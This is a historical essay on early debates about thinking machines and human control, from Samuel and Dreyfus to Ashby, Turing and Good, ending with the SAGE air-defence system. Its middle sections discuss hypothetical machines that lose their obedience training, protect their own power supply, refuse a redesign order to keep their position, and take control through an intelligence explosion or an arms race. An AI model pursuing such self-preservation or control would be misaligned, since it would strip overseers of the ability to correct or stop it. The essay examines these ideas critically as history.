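Not all Soviet specialists played down the machine's abilities, however. One Russian cyberneticist, on hearing Simon's ten-year forecast for chess, called it "conservative". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the remark from an essay by RAND's Paul Armer and repeated it as an example of credulity about the subject. Engineers in both countries disagreed among themselves on the question.

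### The instructor on top

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce unemployment. He also predicted that people would build or program machines to outperform them in most forms of mental activity. He suspected that existing machines could already do so if people were clever enough to write the right programs. He found it paradoxical that, to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine".

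He explained the paradox to *Fortune* two years later. Teaching a machine to be intelligent, he said, seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the intelligence being reproduced. Machines would therefore advance only as fast as people's understanding of thinking, and people's ability to control them would grow at the same rate. Burck reported the conclusion that man, as the great originator, would necessarily be on top.

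If this is right, it is a better argument for safety than the one about wills, because nobody could build a dangerously clever machine without first understanding how to manage it. It also explains why Samuel was so relaxed about machines that design better machines.

Samuel had just lost to his own program, which complicated his case that machines could not take control. He said the program used no information or technique that a person could not also use. He attributed its wins to its infallible memory and enormous speed and accuracy, which let it do in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected the same to be true of a championship chess program.

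Samuel's account of checkers is convincing, but it grants the premise Wiener most needed. If a person would need years to work through the analysis behind a move, he cannot check the move before the machine plays it, however well he understands the method. Samuel knew more than anyone about how the program chose its moves, yet at the board he could not say whether a particular move was sound. He used "understanding" to cover both knowing a machine's method, which people need in order to build it, and judging what it is doing at a given moment, which they need in order to correct it in the middle of a task.

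### A brain for a quintillion dollars

Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which people might eventually build and which might act independently of them. He compared the chance of this to that of every American having a coronary on the same night. By Burck's figures, the brain has roughly ten billion nerve cells, each connected to a hundred others on average and some to as many as ten thousand. Nobody knew whether the connections start out random or follow a pattern, or what that pattern was, and Samuel argued that nobody could build a reasonable copy without this knowledge.

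Burck also estimates what the copy would cost. At 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection, he puts the total at more than $1 quintillion, but the arithmetic is wrong. Ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and a trillion connections would cost $10 billion. Even with ten thousand connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed figure. The estimate was not Samuel's, and his case did not depend on it, but it shows how little scrutiny a reassuring number received.

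Samuel's argument depended on ignorance of the wiring, but some engineers were already building networks without knowing what wiring they would end up with. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built a machine called the Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. Its connections strengthened automatically after successful responses, so Rosenblatt did not have to specify each one or understand the final arrangement. The Perceptron was a very modest device and clearly not an independent agent. Still, it improved through a process in which the builder understands the training procedure but not the resulting skill, and Samuel's paradox had ruled out that process for anything more ambitious.

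Samuel never changed his mind. In his 1983 talk he told artificial intelligence researchers that computers have no instinctive desires but "are obedient servants", which will learn if people tell them to and tell them how. By then he thought the field had badly neglected learning, and he was embarrassed to find textbooks still devoting space to his own work from twenty years before.

Samuel last commented on Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), which discusses a reassuring paper by Wiener from 1952. Wiener had written that machines were at a much lower level of organisation than the human organism, and that their dangers were those of human stupidity in material form, not of "an independent will". Samuel praised this as level-headed, but noted that Wiener had greatly underestimated what computers would be able to do. He wrote that Wiener's later warnings came from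 "an almost paranoid obsession" and that events had shown them to be largely unjustified.

Samuel was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981. But both he and Wiener expected machines to become much more capable, so two decades without a disaster could not settle their disagreement about what those later machines would do. Wiener had also been calm in large part because of his low estimate of the computer, which was the part of the 1952 paper that Samuel had to correct.

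### What people cannot put into words

Samuel insisted that someone must instruct the machine at every level. If the programmer has to state every rule, then people cannot program anything they do without knowing how they do it, a consequence Samuel resisted. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT pointed out that someone who picks out a pattern often does not know the basis of the choice, because it is "too complex to be specified explicitly". Burck writes that people in computer circles liked to ask how one would program a machine to write as well as Shakespeare. The programmer would first have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare good, and then formalise the answer down to its most trivial implications. The program would probably be several times as long as the plays, and writing it might take more talent than Shakespeare had.

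Samuel thought such difficulties showed how much work remained, but others saw them as a sign that the work would fail, which led them to the second kind of reassurance.

Mortimer Taube was one of the first to argue this at book length. He was a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, known for a new system for indexing documents. In *Computers and Common Sense*, Taube (1961) examined the evidence that machines could translate languages, learn as people learn, make decisions or carry out any other intelligent operation. The book's subtitle was *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, which Samuel may have had in mind when he wrote the following year that artificial intelligence was not a myth.

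Taube objected to AI researchers' standards of proof, accusing them of treating an aspiration as a result. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) describes one of his main targets, the General Problem Solver, a program with which Newell and Simon hoped to reproduce human problem-solving across many subjects. Taube argued that its abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with the way people use context to solve real problems. He wrote that science "becomes indistinguishable from superstition" when scientists accept an explanation because it could be true and nothing forbids it. He also objected to spending public money on the field's claims, which he compared to those of alchemy and phrenology.

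Taube's criticism was fair when applied to some of the claims researchers were making, but it is weaker as a reason for feeling safe. Someone who wants public money for a project should show that it is likely to work, not just that nothing rules it out. A warning doesn't have to meet that standard, because people reasonably take precautions against things that nobody has shown will happen. The lack of a demonstration therefore did not establish that thinking machines posed no danger.

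### Dreyfus and the four areas

The most famous attack on the new field of artificial intelligence came from RAND itself. Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert through Stuart to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. His report grew out of a talk in August 1964 and annoyed nearly everyone in the field. Armer, who had hired him expecting an impartial critic, held the report back for a while. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer then decided that disliking a conclusion was no reason to suppress it, and the report became one of RAND's best sellers.

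Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by arguing that early successes across the field had been followed by unexpected difficulty. The Logic Theory Program proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was tested on, but its more ambitious successors ran into problems of organisation that Newell admitted were mostly unsolved. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but the early mechanical dictionaries had not led to good translations. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves.

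Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common source. He believed that people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot, because it handles only separate, unambiguous items.

He called the first *fringe consciousness*. A person betting on a horse race looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but also stays vaguely aware, without listing them, of other facts that could be decisive, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A computer would either have to check every possibly relevant fact, and never finish, or exclude some in advance and sometimes miss the one that mattered.

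The second is the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. A programmer could write a planning program to make this distinction for the machine, but that program would need another above it to identify the essential features of a plan. The series of programs would continue without end unless a person drew the distinction himself.

The third is *ambiguity tolerance*. Dreyfus gave the example of "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, which player is ahead and whether a capture would allow a forced mate, and some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer who tries to define everything exactly will end up with a circular definition, and stopping the analysis early will make the program play crudely. A human player makes the idea only as precise as his decision requires.

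From this Dreyfus derived a map of intelligent activity, with four areas and a forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Non-formal activity | Riddles, ordinary language, problems with no fixed structure | Failure |
| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, logic | Success |
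| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Success only to a small extent |

He argued that researchers had succeeded in the two easy areas and had wrongly assumed that more of the same work would bring success in the other two. He compared them to alchemists, who produced quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. Real progress in the other two areas would require a different kind of computer, and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

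### The philosopher and the chess program

Seymour Papert of MIT wrote the longest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). The paper is angry and often funny. Its most useful contribution is to separate three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit, in principle, to what computers can do, that this limit lies only a little beyond what programs had already achieved, and that research had stagnated.

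Papert had little objection to the idea that computers have limits. He observed that neither computers nor people can draw a round square. A limit matters to research only if someone can say where it is, so Dreyfus's argument depends on the third claim, which he had inferred largely from the second. Papert thought this inference was invalid because the failure of one method does not show that every method will fail. Dreyfus would describe the most obvious way to program a task, find that it took too long, and conclude that no digital computer could do the task.

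The horse race example shows another weakness in Dreyfus's proof. A machine that leaves out some possibly relevant facts will sometimes bet worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that human bettors also miss facts, such as the goldenrod, and sometimes bet worse as a result. The proof works if intelligence means never missing anything that matters, but people are not intelligent in that sense.

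Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus put checkers among the simple systems and chess among the complex ones, but no computer could search either game to the end. Burck gives 10<sup>40</sup> choices for a game of checkers. Papert suggested about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and about 30 in a typical chess position. A program that looks six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, has to consider 7<sup>6</sup>, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, in chess. Chess is about six thousand times harder by this measure, a large difference but one that better programs and faster machines can overcome. Papert asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, a question he found Dreyfus had not considered.

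Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later article of his was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which beat him soundly. A newsletter for artificial intelligence researchers printed the game under Dreyfus's sentence. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the field, not predicting its future, which is a fair reading of the sentence by itself. Papert replied that this left Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's method had misled him about the boundary of what machines could do. If it did not count, the boundary was beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers were not deluding themselves by working within it.

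Papert had the stronger argument about method. Digital computers have since passed the limits Dreyfus set for them, in language as well as in chess. But the forecasts Dreyfus mocked did not come true on time, and he saw earlier than most researchers that the hardest thing to program would be the ordinary sense of what matters in a situation.

### Capability and takeover

Dreyfus was arguing about what computers could do, and he did not ask whether they might escape human control. He borrowed the logician Hao Wang's description of computers as "persistent, plodding slaves", but used it to explain what they were good for. He advised combining people and machines, which resembles the mixed systems that Wiener recommended. A chess player, for example, could pick out the interesting part of a position and let the computer count out the alternatives.

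Dreyfus's report could comfort someone who feared machines of superior intelligence. If digital computers could never manage ordinary language or everyday problems, they would hardly outwit the human race. But Dreyfus confined his claims to digital computers and left open what a machine of a different design might do. Samuel had also made an exception for brain-like machines. Both men had reasons for confidence about the computers they knew, but neither had shown much about machines that worked like a brain.

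The report's argument does not reduce the other dangers. If Dreyfus was right that a computer cannot tell the essential from the accidental, then a computer in charge of an air defence system will miss a decisive fact that nobody thought to list, and a computer that learns from a war game will miss what the score leaves out. Wiener raised both cases. A machine that lacks the human sense of what matters is the kind that would carry out a badly stated goal to the letter, so the stronger Dreyfus's argument is, the more reason there is to worry about where people put such machines. The machine's limits protect people only if they recognise those limits and keep it away from decisions it cannot make well.

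Papert saw a related danger in the report's popularity. He thought many people praised it because they liked its conclusion and did not care how well it was reasoned. He sympathised with those who feared that computers threatened society and its values. But he wrote that the "steady encroachment of the computer must be faced", and called it cowardice to respond by hiring philosophers to promise that the machine would come no further. Defenders of artificial intelligence rarely criticised the sceptics, as Papert did here, for making people feel too safe.

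### The obedient slave

Armer defended the research that Dreyfus's report attacked, although he had reluctantly published the report. In his essay *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, which appeared in a 1963 anthology, he reviewed the common arguments against machine intelligence and found them weak. He wanted to persuade readers to tolerate the research and did not warn of any danger.

Armer treated intelligence as a continuum, with existing programs near the low end and people much further along. He proposed measuring progress by milestones. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that a good milestone is a clearly defined task that machines may eventually manage but that only people can do at present, so nobody can deny that it takes thought. Fixing the task in advance stops a sceptic from deciding, once a machine has done it, that it never required intelligence.

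He called Samuel's kind of reasoning the "obedient slave" argument. He accepted that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, but replied that nobody had shown a limit to what people can tell it to do. They can tell it to learn, to revise its own rules or to look for methods they have not thought of, so its obedience places no known limit on what it can do.

Later writers made the same reply. A piece in Creative Computing (1977) traces what it calls the "stupid-computer myth" back to Ada Lovelace and grants that the claim is true "in a certain literal sense", because a computer must have a program and does exactly what the program specifies. Another passage in Creative Computing rejects two conclusions people drew from this: that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, and that the programmer can accurately predict its behaviour.

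Dreyfus thought that Armer's way of arguing could have defended alchemy just as well. Armer had written that even if machine intelligence has some upper bound, there is no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it. Two other researchers had added that no evidence, logical argument or theorem had revealed an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrote the researchers' sentence for a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could have said with equal truth that nobody had proved the philosopher's stone impossible. A missing proof of impossibility gives researchers no reason to expect success, and by 1965 there was some evidence that the easy progress was over. Dreyfus did concede that people had made gold from lead three hundred years later, by working on the nucleus of the atom.

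Taube wanted researchers to show that machines could think, while Armer wanted sceptics to show that they could not. Either position was defensible when the subject was research funding. Armer's reply also applies to the question of danger. It does not prove that machines will become powerful, but it does show that we cannot infer they are safe merely because they follow instructions. Armer used it to defend the machines' potential, and he seems not to have considered that a machine able to carry out any order might also carry out a disastrous one.

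## The case that machines more intelligent than people would take control

Armer had argued that having to follow instructions puts no known limit on what a machine can do. If so, people might one day instruct a machine to become more intelligent than they are. Between 1948 and 1970, a few writers asked who would then be in charge, and several expected it to be the machine. They usually made the case briefly, at the end of an article or talk about something else. Only the statistician I. J. Good returned to it often enough to set it out as an argument.

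### Ashby's planning machine

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a central figure in British cybernetics, ended a 1948 article with an early version of the argument that machines more intelligent than people would take control. *Design for a Brain*, published that December in the magazine *Electronic Engineering*, described the homeostat, a machine he had just built from military surplus parts. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, explains how it worked. Each of its four identical units had a metal vane that could swing in a trough of water. When a vane was off centre, it sent current to the other units and disturbed their vanes; at the centre, it sent none. Each unit also fed current back to its own vane, at a setting taken from a table of random values. While the vanes were off centre, the units kept changing these settings until they found a combination that brought all four vanes to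 rest.

Ashby did not specify which combination of settings would bring the homeostat back into balance. He considered its return to balance equivalent to learning in a brain, and popular magazines and radio programmes briefly promoted it as an "artificial brain". The method was crude, because the machine tried combinations at random. Its four units had 25 settings each, which gave about 390,000 combinations, and ten such units would have had about 95 trillion.

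Ashby thought that a perfected homeostat might play chess with more subtlety than its designer. He then imagined people using one to plan a whole society. He saw a danger that it would act selfishly, because a homeostat selects actions by how they affect its own stability, regardless of whether they benefit anyone else. Its makers would train it to serve them, but he expected a machine whose powers really developed to recover from this training eventually. Its plans would begin to favour its own supply of electricity and spare parts. Society would by then depend on its planning, so each step would look reasonable. People would agree to bury the machine for safety and lock its power switches in the "on" position, and might hardly notice when it arranged to do without its human attendants. Ashby suggested that the simplest way to find out what would happen was to build the machine and see.

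His prediction about training follows from the way the homeostat works. Training gives the machine particular settings, but a homeostat keeps its settings only as long as they leave it stable, so it will lose any part of its training that conflicts with its stability. The same mechanism is also an answer to Samuel's objection, made twelve years later, that machines have no will. Once its power supply is among the things that can disturb it, the planner only has to keep doing what a homeostat does.

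The weak point is the assumption that a highly capable machine would work on this principle. Engineers could build a planner that scores each plan by its benefit to people and has no measure of its own condition. Such a planner would not be selfish, but it might still act as a selfish machine would and protect its electricity supply, because it could not benefit anyone without power.

### Another species of the thinking genus

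Turing, who had corresponded with Ashby about brains and machines in 1946, discussed machine takeover in a lecture for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. In the lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He thought the machines would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

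Turing concluded that machines would "therefore" take control, but he had given reasons only why they would become more intelligent than people, not why the more intelligent party ends up in control. His reference to *Erewhon*, where machines gain power through people's dependence on them, suggests that he may have had a gradual transfer in mind rather than a revolt.

Turing was less definite in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of 15 May 1951. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not explain how people would recognise a strategic moment when dealing with something more intelligent than themselves. Wiener later raised the same difficulty about switching a machine off.

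Turing had thought much harder about whether such machines were possible. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints part of a letter he wrote in about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer. He told her that attempts to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail, because the difference was "largely a quantitative matter". He argued that if a statistical description captures what a neuron does, a large and fast enough computer can calculate samples of how a network of neurons will behave. He conceded that people might never have enough storage, or might fail to find the right program even if they did. He wrote that success would produce "another species of the thinking genus" rather than an artificial man.

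Turing also wanted the machine to learn for itself. In the Manchester lecture he said it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure grew into a form chosen in advance, and that this would be "a gross form of cheating". Ruling this out makes sense when testing whether a machine is really intelligent, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to control the machine, because its makers must not decide beforehand how it will turn out.

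### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. Whether the result was utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter.

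The better-known version of the argument about machine intelligence is a single paragraph near the beginning of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Most of this long paper is about memory, meaning and networks of artificial neurons.

Good first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that was superhuman at mathematics but poor at handling people would not qualify. His next step follows from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine must be better at it than any person.

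Good then says that the machine could design even better machines. He does not explain why these would be better than the machine itself, as well as better than anything people could design, but if the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can do, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. However, Good compares the machine with "any man", while the people who built it would be a large organisation drawing on decades of other people's work. A machine that outdid each of its designers individually might still do worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine would make up the difference, if its owners could afford it.

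In the last step of the argument, each machine designs a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* had made it more than thirty years earlier, in 1932. In the story, which Taylor and Dorin summarise, intelligent machines facing an alien invasion design a superintelligent machine, which sets off further rounds of design. The last machine in the series defeats the invaders and is the only thing left alive on Earth. Good presented the idea without a story, as separate premises that readers could accept or reject.

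Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a British computer expert, had said on television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomic, but thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this. He was guessing that the step from ordinary human ability to something far beyond it is small, and his argument for an intelligence explosion depends on much the same guess.

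The second objection came from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good treated this as a technical difficulty, which he considered solved because the machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. His reply preserves the explosion, but it is unsettling, because a machine that refuses an instruction in order to keep its position, and then gathers equipment to improve itself, already closely resembles Ashby's planner.

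Unlike Samuel, Good did not think that people had to understand intelligence thoroughly before building it. They would need to learn more about the brain, but once they had chosen the right parameters, an artificial neural network would largely learn the meanings of words on its own. Its instructor would reward and punish it, much as one teaches a child, and would not need to know more about meaning than a child's teacher does. Good therefore expected machines that nobody fully understood, whereas Samuel's reassurance depended on understanding and ability growing together.

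### When improvement speeds up and when it stops

Good's premises imply that each machine can improve on the one before, but not that an explosion would follow. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, machines could keep improving forever without passing a fixed level.

Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 110. (No such scale exists, and the numbers serve only to show the pattern.) Let *r* be the size of each gain divided by the size of the gain before it. After *n* rounds the score is

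100 + 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … + *r*<sup>*n*−1</sup>).

| *r* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 119 | 120 | Levels off at 120 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 141 | 165 | Levels off at 200 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 200 | Rises steadily without limit |
| 1.5 | 110 | 232 | 1,233 | Rises faster and faster |

A more able designer finds larger improvements, which raises *r*, but the easy improvements are made first, which leaves harder ones for later designers and lowers *r*. Good considered only the first effect, so his "unquestionably" is too strong. Nobody in 1965 could measure *r*, and it could change from one round to the next.

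A series that levels off may still be dangerous. With *r* at 0.9 there is no explosion, but the machines end up at twice the level of the first ultraintelligent one, which was by definition already far beyond any person. The argument that superior intelligence brings control depends only on a machine being well above human level. An explosion widens the gap and, perhaps more importantly, gives people less time to react.

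The time people would have to respond depends on how long each round of redesign takes. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take just under four years. If every new machine also takes a year to manufacture, however clever its designer, the same ten rounds take about fourteen. Good expected the first machine to be enormously expensive, with millions of units working in parallel, so manufacturing and funding would probably have limited the speed of the early rounds. In Wiener's terms, slow manufacture gives people more time to notice trouble and correct it.

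### From intelligence to power

Roger MacGowan, who worked on computing in the US Army's missile programme, stated the conclusion in its most general form. In *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), written with Frederick Ordway, he discussed civilisations on other planets as well as our own, and argued that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must expect them to dominate it. A claim about every such society has to rest on something about intelligence itself, rather than on the laziness of twentieth-century officials or the Cold War.

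Marvin Minsky, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, was more cautious. In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, or that people would always be able to compete with them. He left open whether people could keep "some sort of control", "assuming that we would want to". He thought that either way, the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for.

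Human experience gives the general claim little support. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and many don't want to. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve goals, and someone can have a great deal of it without wanting power or anything else in particular. MacGowan's conclusion would fail if it depended on the premise that intelligent things naturally want to rule.

Defenders of the argument can reply that people differ too little from one another for the comparison to be very informative. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared species instead. In *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison illustrates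 well how little the weaker party's wishes may count. But it doesn't show how likely people are to end up in that position, because rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want, and the builders of an ultraintelligent machine would have the chance to do both.

A machine might also take control without wanting to rule. Ashby's planner gains control as a by-product of keeping itself stable. Rivalry between nations could lead to a takeover too, as in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), where the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one improves itself enough to take over the planet. Muehlhauser (2012) thinks such a race may be a particularly likely way for a takeover to happen. Each side fears what the other's machine will do, so it has a reason to give its own machine more authority than it would like. Even a government that saw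 the danger clearly might do this.

To take control, a machine also needs some means of acting on the world. A program that can only print answers to algebra questions has little scope for this, however intelligent it is. Good, however, thought that his machine would be easier to educate if it were "somewhat of a robot", and he wanted it to have a large computer and a multimillion-dollar information system at its command. He expected it to become fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. A machine that teaches its instructor could influence events through him, even if it could only print text.

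MacGowan's general claim is therefore too strong, since highly intelligent machines with modest aims and few connections to the world might never dominate anyone. A more defensible claim is that once people can no longer outwit a more intelligent machine or check its advice, whether they keep control will depend much more on the machine's aims than on their own alertness.

### "Docile enough"

This is why so much depends on Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The proviso looks circular at first. A docile machine would give honest advice, but people would hardly need it. They couldn't trust advice from a machine that wasn't docile, and they wouldn't be clever enough to check it.

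Good's proviso that the first machine be docile makes better sense when applied to a series of machines. A docile first machine could help people keep control of later, cleverer ones, which they could not do alone. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all these successors, on principles he did not try to guess, so continued control depends on the first machine being docile and passing that docility on. The risk accumulates with each generation. If each had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the docility of the one before, independently of the rest, the tenth successor would have about a 60 per cent chance of being docile. Cleverer designers might be better at preserving docility, and the later chances would then be higher.

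Good did not explain why the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile. His comparison with the education of a child gives little reason to expect it, since children do not reliably obey. Good cited *Design for a Brain* by Ashby, who had predicted that a machine's training in obedience would wear off as its powers grew. No ultraintelligent machine existed in 1965, so neither man had evidence of how one would behave. It might have been docile, but nobody had good grounds for assuming so.

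Good's attempt to put a monetary value on the machine shows how much the assumption matters. An economist had estimated that J. M. Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good half-jokingly valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He estimated that simulating all of a man's neurons at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million. By these figures, spending £100 million is worthwhile if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the machine. But Good also said that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, because the human race might become redundant. If disaster would be as bad as success would be good, and is more likely, then building the machine has a negative expected value, however little is spent on it.

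Good nevertheless opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the social problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created. Someone who expects a catastrophe without the machine can reasonably accept a large risk in building it. Good did not estimate the risk of building the machine or the risk of going without it, so his readers could not tell whether building it was worthwhile.

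These men took the end of human control seriously but proposed few precautions. Turing mentioned switching off the power, and Ashby described training that he expected to fail. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This advice is sound as far as it goes, but it is open to Wiener's argument about machines that pursue their goals literally, since somebody has to say what serving human beings means. Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. It also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. The association was the only one of these measures that people could have taken at once, without knowing how the machine would work.

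According to James Barrat's account on Gizmodo, Good wrote in 1998 that he had come to suspect the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

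## The military's case that people would remain in command

Military planners seldom discussed what a computer is, the basis of Samuel's confidence, or what it cannot do, the basis of Dreyfus's. They were buying computers to help them fight a nuclear war, and had to decide, one step at a time, which jobs to give the machine and which to keep for officers. They thought this division of work made the result safe. By their reasoning, if a machine only informs people and carries out their orders, its ability hardly matters, as long as its owners keep it in that role.

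The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was the first large system that planners divided in this way. Its first sector, around New York, became operational on 26 June 1958.

### From the radar to the interceptor

SAGE split the country into sectors, each with a direction centre in a four-storey concrete blockhouse. The centres gave visitors *Sage*, a paper by the system's designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, which describes what happened inside. The second floor held two identical computers. One ran the sector's air defence while the other stood by, and a program of 75,000 instructions controlled all the automatic operations. More than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen ran the sector, most of them at consoles on the fourth floor.

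Long-range radars sent their data over telephone lines straight into the computer. Less regular reports, such as those from ground observers, came by voice or teletype, and staff punched some of them onto cards. The computer converted everything to a single set of map positions, calculated each aircraft's position and speed, and drew tracks on the operators' screens, which it refreshed every two and a half seconds.

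People took over at this point. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (The Computer Museum History Center, 1998) reproduces the narration of an Air Force film of the period that follows an imaginary raid through the building. Tracking operators pass an unidentified track to the identification section, whose staff judge it hostile, and an alarm sounds in the weapons section. The senior officers assess the threat and assign the track to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters. He hands the interception to an intercept director, who supervises it from his console.

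The computer then calculated where the fighters could meet the bombers and what headings the fighters should fly. At first a controller read the headings to the pilot by radio, but later a data link sent them directly to a display in the cockpit. After the battle the computer guided the fighters home.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Sending radar data to the direction centre | Machine |
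| Calculating positions and following tracks | Machine, with operators monitoring |
| Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile | Operators |
| Choosing a weapon and committing it | Officers |
| Calculating the interception and sending guidance | Machine, with an officer supervising |
| Final attack | Pilot, or the missile's own radar |

In a "semi-automatic" system, the computer would do the work that people were too slow to do, and people would keep making the judgements. Everett and colleagues wrote that operators were needed above all for "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment". They presented this as one of the tasks that people still did better, and noted that operators recognised certain patterns faster than "any of our present computers". That is a good practical reason for keeping people, but it would no longer apply if computers improved.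 The designers did not say that an officer should make the decision even if a machine could make it better.

Accounts differ slightly on how much the machine decided. According to a Federation of American Scientists page, automatic processing took over several jobs from people, including assigning targets to weapons. In both the designers' paper and the film, an officer chooses the weapon with the computer's predicted interception points in front of him. When someone at the 1998 lecture asked whether the system could launch without human intervention, Les Earnest, an engineer who had worked on SAGE's control of weapons, answered that a launch always required two levels of people. The historian Paul Edwards added that the designers had nevertheless considered automatic launch. If so, they could have built the system differently and chose to leave people in charge.

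The officers had real authority, but they exercised it through the computer. None of them could see the sky. Each looked at data that the program had selected for his job, and a second small screen could show him why the computer had rejected something he had tried to do. An officer who doubted a track could ask for more information, but most of it came from the same machine. The staff could overrule the computer but could no longer do its work themselves. The designers conceded that the sector would have no air defence if the computing system stopped, so they installed two computers.

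A mistake by SAGE mattered less with fighters, because a pilot sent after an airliner would have a chance to look at it before he fired. SAGE also controlled the Bomarc, an unmanned missile, which had nobody aboard to make that check.

### The automation debate

The decision to automate took almost three years. At the end of 1950 the Air Force was building a network of 75 radar stations, and critics calculated that the defences would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking bomber force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, asked MIT to study the problem. McMullen describes what followed in *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, the Air Defense Command's official history.

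The MIT study, Project Charles, brought together 28 scientists and engineers in February 1951. In August they reported that they knew of no new invention comparable with radar that would solve the problem simply. But they were optimistic about the high-speed digital computer, and predicted that an automated system covering one air division, a region of the defence network, could be working by the end of 1956. The Air Force accepted their recommendations, and MIT set up the Lincoln Laboratory to carry them out.

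The scientists who met in the summer of 1952 and proposed the radar line across the far north estimated that existing and planned defences would shoot down at most 20 per cent of attacking bombers. With a concentrated effort and the technical breakthroughs they expected, the figure might rise to between 60 and 70 per cent. The group wanted fully automatic communications for controlling the defences, and admitted that its proposals would cost several billion dollars.

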